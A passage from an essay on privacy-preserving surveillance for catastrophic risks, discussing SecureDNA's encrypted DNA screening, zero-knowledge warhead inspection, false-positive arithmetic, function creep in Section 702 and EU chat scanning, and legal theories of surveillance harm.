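- *Output verification.* The recipient can check that the processing followed the rules, as an auditor does.
- *Flow governance.* Nobody can change the rules alone, just as nobody can open a two-key deposit box alone.

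Bostrom's tag makes most of these difficult because its video shows officers hundreds of facts they don't need along with the one they do. Anyone who receives a copy can use it for something else. Overseers can monitor the officers, but they would need monitoring too.

Cryptography can sometimes reveal the one relevant fact and keep the rest hidden. Suppose the police know that the same person robbed three banks and want to know whose phone was near all three. Traditionally, they would collect tens of thousands of phone records and look for a name that appears three times. Garfinkel describes a method from 2014 that gives them only the names on all three lists, perhaps one or two people. These could include an innocent person, such as a courier who passed all three banks.

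Trask and colleagues do not settle which flows of information are good. Nielsen's 2023 proposal for "provably beneficial surveillance" includes an answer in its aim. Such surveillance would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. He uses "provable" to mean very strongly guaranteed, with mathematical proofs where they apply and practical safeguards where they do not.

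Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, says that a detection system that reveals only violations is not possible "with current understanding". He wants people to be protected by technology or the laws of nature rather than by a trusted authority, which is a single point of failure. The two examples he finds promising are encrypted DNA screening and zero-knowledge inspection of nuclear weapons.

Mathematicians can prove that an encrypted exchange reveals nothing beyond an agreed result, if certain calculations are as hard as experts believe. An agency can also prove, without publishing the details, that its software followed an approved rule. Garfinkel traces this technique to a 2016 paper by Joshua Kroll. These methods cannot prove that the rule is wise, that people gave the software honest information, or that a later government will keep the rule.

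### Screening DNA orders without reading them

Biologists buy custom DNA online or make it on a benchtop machine. Someone could build a dangerous virus the same way, so many suppliers check orders against a list of hazards. The order may be a trade secret, and the full list is kept secret because it would help an attacker avoid detection.

Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe SecureDNA, a free system that protects both. It works in five steps:

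1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, each at least 30 DNA letters long.
2. It turns each piece into a number and disguises the number with a random secret of its own.
3. It sends the disguised number to several key servers. Each applies its own share of a secret key and returns the result.
4. The software combines the results and removes its disguise. This leaves a code that depends only on the piece of DNA and the key.
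5. The software sends the code to a database of hazards, which SecureDNA has encoded with the same key. Identical pieces have identical codes, so the database can find a match without containing any readable DNA. It returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated receipt.

A toy example shows how the supplier removes the disguise. Suppose the piece of DNA becomes the number 2 and the supplier's random secret is 3. The supplier sends 2³, or 8, to two servers. The key is 5, split between the servers into shares of 2 and 3. One server returns 8², or 64, and the other returns 8³, or 512. The supplier multiplies these to get 32,768, then takes the cube root to get 32. This is 2⁵, the original number raised to the power of the key, although the servers received only the 8 and neither had the whole key. In this example anyone could work out the key from the answer, but the real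 system uses a kind of arithmetic in which that would take far too long.

The pieces are so short that, without the key, someone could encode a huge number of possible pieces and look for matches. The servers also limit how many requests they answer. In one arrangement that Baum and colleagues describe, any three of five servers can encode an order. The system regularly replaces their shares of the key, so an attacker would have to break into three servers at about the same time.

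| Party | What it can see | What others must trust it to do |
|---|---|---|
| DNA supplier | The whole order and the result | Screen every order and keep it confidential |
| Operators of the key servers | Disguised numbers | Not pool their shares of the key |
| Operator of the database | The order's length and any matches | Give honest answers |
| Compilers of the list | The hazards | List only real hazards |
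| SecureDNA Foundation | Applications for certificates | Issue certificates and software honestly |

The screeners therefore can't see an innocent order, but the company that makes the DNA can. If a lab makes the DNA itself on a benchtop machine, no outsider needs to see what it is making.

The hidden list is harder to check than the hidden order. If somebody added a harmless gene to the list, outsiders might not find out until a customer ordered that gene. SecureDNA reduces the problem by showing the supplier which publicly known hazard an order matched, and so far all of its entries are publicly known. But the system could also hold secret entries for newly discovered dangers, and a customer whose order matched one could not get the same explanation.

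Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found a weakness in the system even though cryptographers had rigorously proved its underlying method secure. The researchers did not break that method, but they found that the key servers and database could not reliably verify whom they were communicating with, which weakened the limits on requests. SecureDNA fixed this in its next version by changing about five lines of code.

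The reviewers also learned that the system relies heavily on staff and unpublished software to spot suspicious use. They call the foundation the "singular root of trust", because it issues the certificates and releases the software. SecureDNA requires much less trust than a company that reads every order, but it still depends on one organisation behaving well.

### What screening catches, and who must use it

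The SecureDNA team tested the system on more than 150,000 real orders for genes and shorter pieces of DNA, totalling 67 million letters. The system denied 0.41 per cent of the genes. The team found no random false alarms, meaning that every denied gene came from a listed hazard or a close relative of one. With no random errors in 150,000 orders, the true rate is probably below 1 in 50,000.

This is very good evidence that the software recognises dangerous DNA, but not that the customers were dangerous. As far as anyone knows, they were all legitimate. Nearly two in five denials involved relatives of the listed viruses, although almost all of these relatives can cause disease in people or animals.

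SecureDNA uses exemptions for legitimate customers. A biosafety officer at the scientist's institution approves work with a pathogen such as avian influenza, and the scientist attaches a digital token to each order. When a token allows an order through, the system notifies the laboratory head, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers. A scientist without an institution can pay a commercial service to vet the work. Baum and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would initially fail the screening, so few biologists would need an exemption.

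The system is also cheap. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of central hardware would screen all the world's DNA synthesis for five years, not counting staff and the suppliers' own computers. By comparison, monitoring everyone at Bostrom's price would cost over a trillion dollars a year.

Members of an industry consortium, which handles an estimated 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis, have screened orders voluntarily for years. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening compulsory for much American research. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains the rules. By October 2027, anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check who their customers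 are and screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that the screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The policy does not require encryption like SecureDNA's, and its other requirements provide less privacy. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and screening services must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. If they report every order that initially fails, most reports will concern legitimate scientists, and police will have records of ordinary permit requests.

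Privately funded laboratories are exempt, but two bills in Congress would end that exemption. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises the reactions that *Science* collected from biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, welcomed the policy but said parts of its wording were still vague. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, or other ways of altering DNA.

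Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are making parallel efforts, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), which also suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of the funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants attackers to remain unsure which suppliers would let an order through. That uncertainty makes screening more effective, but it also prevents the public from knowing exactly how well the system works.

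### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

If a country agrees to dismantle 100 nuclear warheads, it could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. Inspectors would like to look inside, but a warhead's design is among the country's most closely guarded secrets. One solution is a sealed computer that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. Each side may then suspect the other of tampering with the computer.

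Physicists at Princeton developed a method for checking a warhead without recording its design. It is a physical form of *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the warhead matches a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile.

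The inspection relies on neutrons, which pass more easily through some parts of a warhead than others. A panel of detectors behind the warhead would normally record an image of what is inside. To hide the design, the host country secretly loads the panel beforehand with the inverse of the image it expects. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector and 800 reach another. The host loads 700 counts into the first and 200 into the second. After the test, every detector on the panel shows 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. If the object is a dummy that lets 500 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector shows 1,200 and the inspector knows that something is wrong.

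The host could try to cheat by loading a panel with the inverse image of the dummy. To prevent this, the host must prepare two panels, and the inspector decides at random which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. A panel made to match the dummy will give the wrong result behind the real warhead. The host therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of cheating undetected once, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing it ten times in a row. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, compares the procedure to laying a photograph over its own negative.

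A match is never exact, because a count of 1,000 naturally varies by about 32. The inspector could therefore miss a difference of one or two per cent without a longer test. A false alarm would also leak information, as it does when the dog barks at an innocent bag. If a genuine warhead were slightly out of position, the result would not be uniform, and the inspector would see traces of the design.

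The detectors need no electronics, so neither side has to trust the other's computers. But the inspector has to trust that the reference warhead is genuine, and the host has to make sure the inspector has not brought in another sensor.

Zero-knowledge inspection is much further from practical use than DNA screening, and no treaty uses it yet. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a successful test on arrangements of metal cubes, not warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that such methods often need specialised hardware and provide only a limited, one-time measurement. An international partnership has spent over a decade developing ways to verify disarmament, but its tests have been notional exercises.

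### How many innocent people a detector flags

DNA screening and warhead inspection both examine particular things. A detector that examines everyone has a much harder task, because almost everyone is innocent. The number of innocent people it flags for each plotter it catches is

*f* × (1 − *r*) / (*s* × *r*)

where *f* is the share of innocent people that it wrongly flags, *s* is the share of plotters that it catches, and *r* is the share of all the people screened who are plotters.

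If one person in a million is a plotter, a world of 8 billion people has 8,000 plotters. A detector that catches all of them but flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people each year will flag about 8 million innocent people a year, or about 1,000 for every plotter caught. If it catches only half the plotters, the ratio doubles to about 2,000.

Keeping the error rate to 0.1 per cent a year, or one innocent person flagged in every 1,000, is also much harder than it sounds. If the software judges what each person is doing once a minute for 16 hours a day, it makes about 350,000 judgements per person per year. It can therefore wrongly flag someone only once in every 350 million judgements.

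Bostrom thinks that after nuclear attacks on several cities, a frightened public would probably support jailing 100 innocent people for every plotter. If only one person in a million is a plotter, even that ratio would require an error rate of about 0.01 per cent, and the authorities would jail 800,000 innocent people. He also mentions a policy of jailing anyone who has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack, which allows almost the same ratio. Evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among everyone else to raise a person's probability of being a plotter to even 1 per cent.

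The ratio would get worse over time. Once the authorities had jailed the first 8,000 plotters, only new ones would remain to be found. If 400 people became plotters each year, the same 0.01 per cent error rate would put 2,000 innocent people in prison for every new plotter, and under a permanent ban this would happen every year.

Screening only the people who order a particular material changes the numbers. For illustration, the table assumes that a million people a year order synthetic DNA and that the detector catches every plotter among them.

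| People screened | Plotters among them | Error rate | Innocents flagged a year | Innocents per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, everyone | 8,000 | 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 8 billion, everyone | 8,000 | 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 1 million DNA buyers | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million DNA buyers | 80 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 12.5 |

If plotters are as rare among DNA buyers as in the general population, the buyers include only one plotter and the ratio does not improve, but screening buyers mistakenly flags 1,000 people instead of 8 million. The ratio improves only if plotters are more common among buyers, as they will be if they need the material to carry out their plans. In the last row, one plotter in 100 tries to buy the material. This screening does not detect plotters who use a different method.

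The ratio also matters less when a flag has mild consequences. If SecureDNA initially denied 100 orders a day and only one a year came from a plotter, it would inconvenience over 36,000 innocent customers for each plotter. That is far worse than 100 to one, but few people would object, because a customer with a good reason can get an exemption. Similarly, a 0.1 per cent error rate would give a person an 8 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged in 80 years, which would be tolerable if Bostrom's officers only asked a question but intolerable if each mistake led to prison.

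### A vote by 100 strangers

Bostrom suggests in a note that the public could do some of the monitoring. When the software flagged something, it would send anonymised footage to 100 random citizens. If at least 10 of them thought it needed investigation, the authorities would receive the original footage and the person's identity. He offers this only as an illustration, but it is the most specific safeguard he describes.

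One advantage of the idea is that no officer could single out a personal enemy or a political opponent. It would also take little of people's time. Eight million false flags a year would require 800 million viewings, or an average of one clip per person every ten years.

How well it filters out mistakes depends on how innocent behaviour looks to a stranger. The table assumes that viewers vote independently.

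| Chance that each viewer votes to investigate | Chance that the authorities get the footage | Innocents identified, out of 8 million flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 29,000 | About 280 |
| 5% | 2.8% | 226,000 |
| 10% | 55% | 4.4 million |
| 20% | 99.8% | Nearly 8 million |

The panel would almost always protect someone whose behaviour looked suspicious to only one viewer in 50, such as a person repairing a radio, but almost never someone who alarmed one viewer in five, as a chemist with unfamiliar equipment or a member of an unpopular religious group might. It would also dismiss footage of a skilled bomb-maker 97 per cent of the time if only one viewer in 20 understood what the bomb-maker was doing.

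Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, but here a minority of 10 per cent is enough to expose someone. Raising the threshold would protect unconventional people but also let more plotters through. Replacing random citizens with chemists would help in judging chemistry, though experts are easier to pressure than a changing group of strangers.

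The panel also spreads information that the system should keep secret. One hundred strangers see an innocent person's private life, and a neighbour among them could recognise a voice or a living room even if faces were blurred. Footage of a real plot could show viewers how to make the weapon. If 8,000 plots each went to 100 people, there would be 800,000 viewings, and with one plotter per million people, there would be a 55 per cent chance that at least one viewer was another plotter. That could be disastrous if the method were secret, though it would hardly matter if the method were already public. In Trask and colleagues' terms, the panel improves the system's governance but weakens its input privacy.

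### Known hazards and methods nobody has listed

SecureDNA can hide so much because it simply checks whether a piece of DNA is on the list, regardless of who ordered it or why. Its designers also use software to predict which altered versions of a hazard would still work, and they add many of these to the list. This lets the system catch some sequences that nobody has made before, as long as they resemble known hazards.

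Lists can also change quickly. SecureDNA's staff look for newly published hazards and update the list daily. If Bostrom's blogger explained how to misuse a new laboratory result, a new entry could block the misuse almost at once, provided the misuse required synthetic DNA and every supplier and machine already used the screening. In that case, a narrow detector could respond as fast as universal monitoring.

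It would not help if the attacker discovered the method first. Baum and colleagues expect screening to keep pandemic viruses out of most people's reach for many years, but they also expect AI to weaken screening gradually by designing proteins that function like a known hazard without resembling it. One response is to mark designs at their source. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A watermark could reassure a supplier that a design came from a responsible developer's software. But natural proteins and designs from other software have no watermark, so a supplier could infer little from its absence about whether a sequence was dangerous.

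Another response is to check old orders again. Baum and colleagues suggest that suppliers could store encoded records while several trusted parties hold the keys and release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then find out who ordered a sequence that nobody recognised as dangerous at the time. This might deter an attacker who feared being caught, but it would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

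To stop the first use of an unlisted method, a detector has to infer people's intentions or recognise unusual behaviour. Trask and colleagues explain that some cryptographic techniques can in theory carry out any calculation on hidden data. AI software could therefore analyse encrypted footage from Bostrom's tags for these signs and reveal only the result. This would be slow and expensive for continuous video, but computers may become fast enough.

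The greater difficulty is that the software could be wrong. It can check with certainty whether two codes match, but nobody can prove mathematically that a chemist is planning a murder. Companies that scan private messages face a similar problem when they look for new illegal images instead of copies of known ones. Encryption would protect the people the software cleared, but somebody would still have to look at the footage of everyone it flagged, including many scientists whose methods were merely unusual.

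Warhead inspection has a similar limit. It can confirm that an object matches a known design, but it cannot find a hidden warhead or identify a new design without a reference to compare it with.

The argument's fifth premise is that narrower monitoring cannot both enforce the bans and avoid the loss. This is therefore too strong for listed hazards that depend on a material that suppliers can screen, although officials still have to make the screening universal and keep its consequences mild for innocent people. The premise remains plausible for new weapons that people could make from ordinary things. To catch the first such weapon, the authorities would have to examine people who had done nothing wrong. Encryption could limit how many of these people an officer saw, but only to the extent that the software was accurate.

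## Whether a narrow monitor would stay narrow and be trusted

A monitor that detected only one kind of weapon could still deter people from lawful activities, because people act on what they believe about it. The authorities could later use it for something else, or it could stay narrow and still not be trusted.

Both worries came up in an online discussion. Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, made the case for a system that would look only for threats above a certain scale and hide everything else from human eyes. A student of information science replied that governments would lobby to use it against conventional terrorism too, and that it would soon become general-purpose. The student added that people would probably distrust even strong, well-publicised guarantees, and would avoid anything stigmatised even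 if the system was not looking for it. Leong agreed that such a system would be terrifying, but feared that not having one might be worse.

### A system built in advance and kept on standby

Bostrom's standby system would exist before any dangerous discovery, but governments would at first use only a small part of it. He accepts that even an idle system would have some of the drawbacks of an active one, and quotes the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home, which the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras "would be difficult to dismantle" and might eventually come under the control of people who would misuse them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

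Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the monitoring system. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. This is a good point, since a government that had just lost a city would build quickly and with few safeguards. But a public frightened by such a loss could also demand that the government remove the safeguards from a system it already had.

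An idle camera also looks much like an active one. A visible shutter would reassure people more than a promise would, but in an emergency the authorities would need to open billions of shutters within hours. That would require remote control, which people would then have to trust.

A permanent system gives every future government a chance to widen its use. Suppose that there is a chance *w* each year that the authorities start using a narrow system more widely, and a chance *n* each year that they withdraw the wider use once they have it. In the long run, the share of time that the system spends in wider use is

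*w* / (*w* + *n*)

The table assumes that *w* is 2 per cent.

| Yearly chance of withdrawing a wider use | How long it lasts on average | Share of time in wider use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 17% |
| 2% | 50 years | 50% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 80% |
| None | For ever | 100%, eventually |

Keeping a system narrow therefore depends as much on how easily people can reverse an extension as on how rarely officials propose one. Extensions may well be common and reversals rare. Once the cameras exist, searching the footage for stolen cars as well as bombs requires little more than new software. A politician who opposed this after a murder would have to tell the victim's family why nobody would look at a recording that might identify the killer.

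Something similar has happened with Section 702, an American law that lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This also sweeps in messages from Americans who communicate with them. Eddington reports that the FBI searched the results for Americans' communications up to 3.4 million times in 2021, including searches for Black Lives Matter protesters, members of Congress and donors to a congressional campaign. Over half of the searches concerned a single investigation into foreign hacking, so the total is a poor measure of political abuse. But the examples show how a narrow rule can fail. The law limited whom the government could target for collection, but officials later searched the collected messages for other people.

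### Scanning private messages and photographs

Technology companies have already designed a narrow detector that finds images of child sexual abuse on ordinary people's phones. End-to-end encryption prevents a company from reading messages as they pass through its servers, so the phone has to check images before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning. A child-protection organisation converts each known image into a short code, or hash, which stays the same if someone resizes the picture or changes its colours slightly. The phone then computes a hash for each of the owner's pictures and compares it with the hashes of the known images.

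In August 2021 Apple announced a version for photographs that Americans uploaded to its iCloud storage. The phone would attach an encrypted record of the comparison to each photograph. Apple could read these records only if about 30 of an owner's photographs matched the list, and an employee would check them before reporting anyone. Apple assumed one false match per million photographs. At that rate, a person with 100,000 innocent photographs would have a 10 per cent chance of at least one false match, but almost no chance of 30 if the errors were independent. A weapons detector could not easily wait for repeated matches in this way, because an attacker may need to make a weapon only once.

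Critics objected mainly to the list of hashes. A phone's owner cannot tell what picture a hash represents, so a government could make Apple add a protest poster and the phone would search for it in the same way. Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and use only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. That would make secret additions harder, but a company cannot refuse a legal order forever if it wants to keep selling phones in that country. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises an October 2021 paper in which a group of security researchers, including Diffie and Schneier, argued that client-side scanning is in practice bulk interception spread across every device.

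Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year an Apple executive explained, as critics had argued, that scanning for one kind of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

The European Union has been arguing about a similar plan since May 2022. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, writes that the European Commission's first draft of a law on child sexual abuse, which critics call Chat Control, included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected the scanning, and eventually the member states did too. The member states' November 2025 position dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

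Companies may still scan unencrypted messages voluntarily, and *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as doing so. The scanning requires an exception to European privacy law. Legislators granted the exception for three years in 2021, extended it in 2024 and let it lapse in April 2026. *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in July they revived it until 2028, with end-to-end encrypted apps still exempt.

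Negotiators are now trying to agree on permanent rules. According to a leaked German cable from November, at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, with a judge's approval. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2* that some governments might accept safeguards such as search plans and reviews after the event.

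But Reuter describes a newer proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the governments' side of the talks, to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that this change could let companies scan messages on users' devices after all. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). Negotiators had not reached a deal by early December 2026 and will next meet on 8 December.

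So far this is mixed evidence of function creep, the gradual use of a monitoring system for new purposes. After five years the exception still covers only child abuse, and the most intrusive proposal has failed twice. However, a temporary permission has lasted past two expiry dates and may become permanent. Detecting grooming is also a different kind of monitoring from detecting known images. Software can find a known image by comparing codes, but to find grooming it has to interpret conversations, including innocent ones between adults and children.

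### A register that stayed closed

The student who answered Leong preferred narrower systems and gave American gun records as an example. Dealers must record who buys their guns, but a 1986 law forbids the federal government to build a national register of guns or their owners. When the police find a gun at a crime scene, federal staff trace it by contacting the manufacturer, then the wholesaler, then the dealer. Dealers who close down send their records to a federal centre, where staff cannot search them by the buyer's name. The FBI must also delete identifying details from most approved background checks within 24 hours.

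These limits have largely held for four decades. In 2016 congressional auditors found that the federal firearms bureau had not always obeyed the restrictions on collecting records, but had not built a general register. The law is clear, the records are scattered, and the central archive cannot be searched by owner's name, which makes misuse harder. Gun owners are also numerous and well organised, with lobbyists who look for violations, whereas chemists with unusual interests have no comparable lobby.

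The same features make the system slow enough that a routine trace can take several days. That delay is acceptable when solving a past crime, but Bostrom's officers would have to stop an attacker before the attack.

Cameras on German motorways check whether lorries have paid their tolls, and the law forbids any other use of the data, even by the police. From 2008 a lorry driver shot at hundreds of other vehicles on the motorways. Investigators still could not use the toll cameras, so they set up their own number-plate readers and caught him in 2013. The rule survived a frightening series of crimes, though it helped that the police had another way to solve them.

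Legal limits on the use of data can be lifted in a greater emergency, as happened with the American census. Census answers were confidential by law, but in 1942 Congress suspended that protection for the war. The following year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C. Congress later restored confidentiality, but by then these people had answered the census and the bureau had shared their details. Deleting their names before the law changed would have protected them.

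### Human and machine watchers

If a monitor stays narrow, people's trust in it may depend on whether they think software or a person is watching. Bostrom's system relies first on software and sends only suspicious footage to a person. Two sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results about which kind of watcher people prefer.

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports an experiment in which 157 students on video calls thought up themes for an amusement park. Some believed an AI was monitoring them, and the others believed a research assistant was. After three minutes, every group received a message saying it was not producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on ideas for attractions. Those in the AI condition came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 in the human condition. They were also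 more likely to criticise the monitoring (31 per cent against 7 per cent). A second experiment made the two conditions more alike and found smaller differences in the same direction.

In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found that participants preferred being tracked by an algorithm to being tracked by a person. When 117 students chose who would track their behaviour during a test, 79 per cent picked an algorithm over a human analyst. In another experiment, 215 business students compared two job offers at companies that tracked employees' social interactions with electronic badges. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.5 if an algorithm controlled the badge and 2.7 if a person did. They expected to worry less about what others thought of them if an algorithm tracked them. Participants in a follow-up preferred a company that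 did not track them at all.

Schlund and Zitek think the purpose of the monitoring explains much of the difference. They asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre. People felt less free under an algorithm than under a human monitor when the monitoring was meant to evaluate them, but not when it only gave them feedback. Purpose cannot be the whole explanation, because Raveendhran and Fast also varied whether an employer would use the data for information or for decisions, and people still preferred the algorithm.

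The two studies may have brought out different fears. Raveendhran and Fast's participants were thinking about embarrassment, which is worse in front of a person. Schlund and Zitek's students had just received a criticism that some thought unfair, and several complained that the AI did not understand what they were doing. If the fears did differ, a chemist wearing Bostrom's tag might want software to monitor the bedroom, so that as few people as possible see it. In the laboratory, the same chemist might fear a false accusation and prefer a person who could recognise a legitimate experiment.

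Bostrom's system would probably relieve embarrassment less than a pure algorithm would. In Raveendhran and Fast's test with students, the "human" condition was an algorithm with human oversight, which is close to Bostrom's design. In that condition 36 per cent of students mentioned worries about being judged, compared with 17 per cent under the algorithm alone. Only 91 students gave usable answers, so these percentages are rough.

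None of these experiments involved police, weapons or politics. The fall in the number of ideas is relevant because coming up with ideas is closer to research than answering a survey is. But Schlund and Zitek think the students may have made less effort because they were annoyed, and a scientist who cares about a project would be less likely to do that. The authorities also can't count on winning trust by explaining the safeguards, since a promise of encryption made no measurable difference in Karpa's study in Kazakhstan.

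### Whether an unused power does harm

Some people would object to the monitor even if they trusted it completely, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether they would have a real grievance. In December 2005, after newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency had been listening to some Americans' international calls without warrants, Richard Posner defended computer searches in the *Washington Post*. He argued that software does not invade privacy by sifting through messages, because "a computer is not a sentient being", and that it even protects privacy by keeping most messages away from intelligence officers. On this view, the harm begins when a person looks, so if Bostrom's software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each year, the other 99.9 per cent would lose no privacy that year.

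Republican theorists, named after an old tradition of political thought and not the American party, think the harm begins before anyone uses the power to interfere. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you. By this definition, a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. After the Snowden revelations, Quentin Skinner made the same complaint about governments' power to read people's emails.

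Posner's view is too narrow for systems that act on their own. If software refuses a scientist's DNA order, the refusal affects her even though nobody has read the order. It also matters who chooses what the software looks for, as the dispute over Apple's list showed.

The republican view risks condemning too much. The philosopher Thomas Simpson points out that a large enough group of neighbours could always oppress someone together, so if the mere possibility counts as domination, nobody can be free. Pettit answers that power dominates people only when they do not control it. A state may therefore have a powerful monitor if the people under it can challenge how officials use it and, if necessary, stop them. But the power to stop the monitor is hard to reconcile with a permanent ban.

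The two views also lead to different designs. Someone who agrees with Posner will try to reduce how often officers look. A republican will want to make it impossible for any official to look alone, perhaps by dividing the cryptographic keys among institutions that distrust each other. Either design could reduce the chilling effect, but the republican one also protects people from officials who stop caring about the rules.

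### Why courts have struggled to hear claims of chill

People who want to challenge a monitor in an American federal court must first show that it has harmed them or is about to. In the late 1960s the US Army collected information on civilians' lawful political activities, partly by sending agents to public meetings. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) a group of activists argued that this discouraged free speech. The Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four, holding that a subjective chill on speech is no substitute for "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

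The justices also doubted that the activists themselves felt any chill, since their own lawyer had said they were not easily cowed. Almost any such case would face this problem. People silenced by the Army's spying will not want to draw attention to themselves by suing, which leaves bolder plaintiffs who are unlikely to have been silenced.

The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) tried to avoid this problem by pointing to steps they had taken, such as flying abroad to meet contacts instead of telephoning them. By another five-to-four vote, the Court held that people cannot create a right to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that is not "certainly impending". It found that the interception the plaintiffs feared depended on five uncertain steps, from a government decision to target their foreign contacts to the capture of their own conversations.

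A risk that depends on five uncertain steps can still be large. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance of interception would be 33 per cent for one contact and 98 per cent for at least one of ten independent contacts. The four dissenting justices thought interception was very likely. Plaintiffs who cannot prove they were watched because the surveillance is secret can sometimes use a leak as proof. In 2015 a federal appeals court let a challenge to the bulk collection of telephone records proceed because a document Snowden disclosed showed that the government had collected the plaintiffs' records.

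Under Bostrom's system, everybody would know that the tags were recording them, so nobody would need a leak to find out. But under *Laird*, a scientist who abandoned a project because she feared a false alarm would still have to persuade a court that her fear was more than a subjective chill.

The justices had reason to be cautious. If fear alone were enough, anyone could challenge any programme by claiming to fear it, and judges would have to decide which fears were reasonable. The European Court of Human Rights has taken a middle position, allowing people to challenge secret surveillance laws without proving that anyone intercepted their messages, particularly if their own country offers no effective remedy. It did so for German lawyers in 1978 and for a Russian journalist in 2015. A country with a permanent monitor could also appoint a public advocate with the right to bring cases for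 people who are too frightened to bring their own.

### What institutions could repair

Published rules would help most people whose work is far from anything banned. Officials could announce what kinds of acts the monitor looks for, who may view recordings and how often they have been viewed. If the exact prohibition is too dangerous to publish, officials would have to settle for publishing a list of permitted work.

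Scientists whose work is close to the ban need more protection. The authorities could promise that if the software raises an alarm about someone who declared a project in advance and followed the plan, that person will be questioned by an inspector, not arrested. If declaring a project took $300 worth of a scientist's time and removed most of the expected cost of false alarms, it would be well worth doing for the earlier example of 200 laboratory sessions, where that cost was $10,000, but not for a single evening's test with an expected cost of $50. The promise would therefore protect established projects better than early, half-formed ideas, unless scientists could declare a laboratory or a general line of work instead of each experiment.

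Independent auditors could check whether officials were keeping to the rules, but a random audit can miss a small number of targeted abuses. If auditors examine 3,000 randomly chosen cases and find no abuse, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one case in 1,000 is abusive. With eight million flags a year, there could still be almost 8,000 abuses, and someone who wanted to spy on the leaders of a new movement might need only 20. Auditors should therefore also examine every search for a named person, and tell the people concerned once it is safe to do so.

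The auditors need protection as well. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has criticised Section 702 searches. Eddington reports that when the board asked the government whether the programme was chilling speech, the government answered that it had not checked because it had no reliable way to do so. In January 2025 the White House dismissed three of the board's members, leaving it with too few to make formal decisions.

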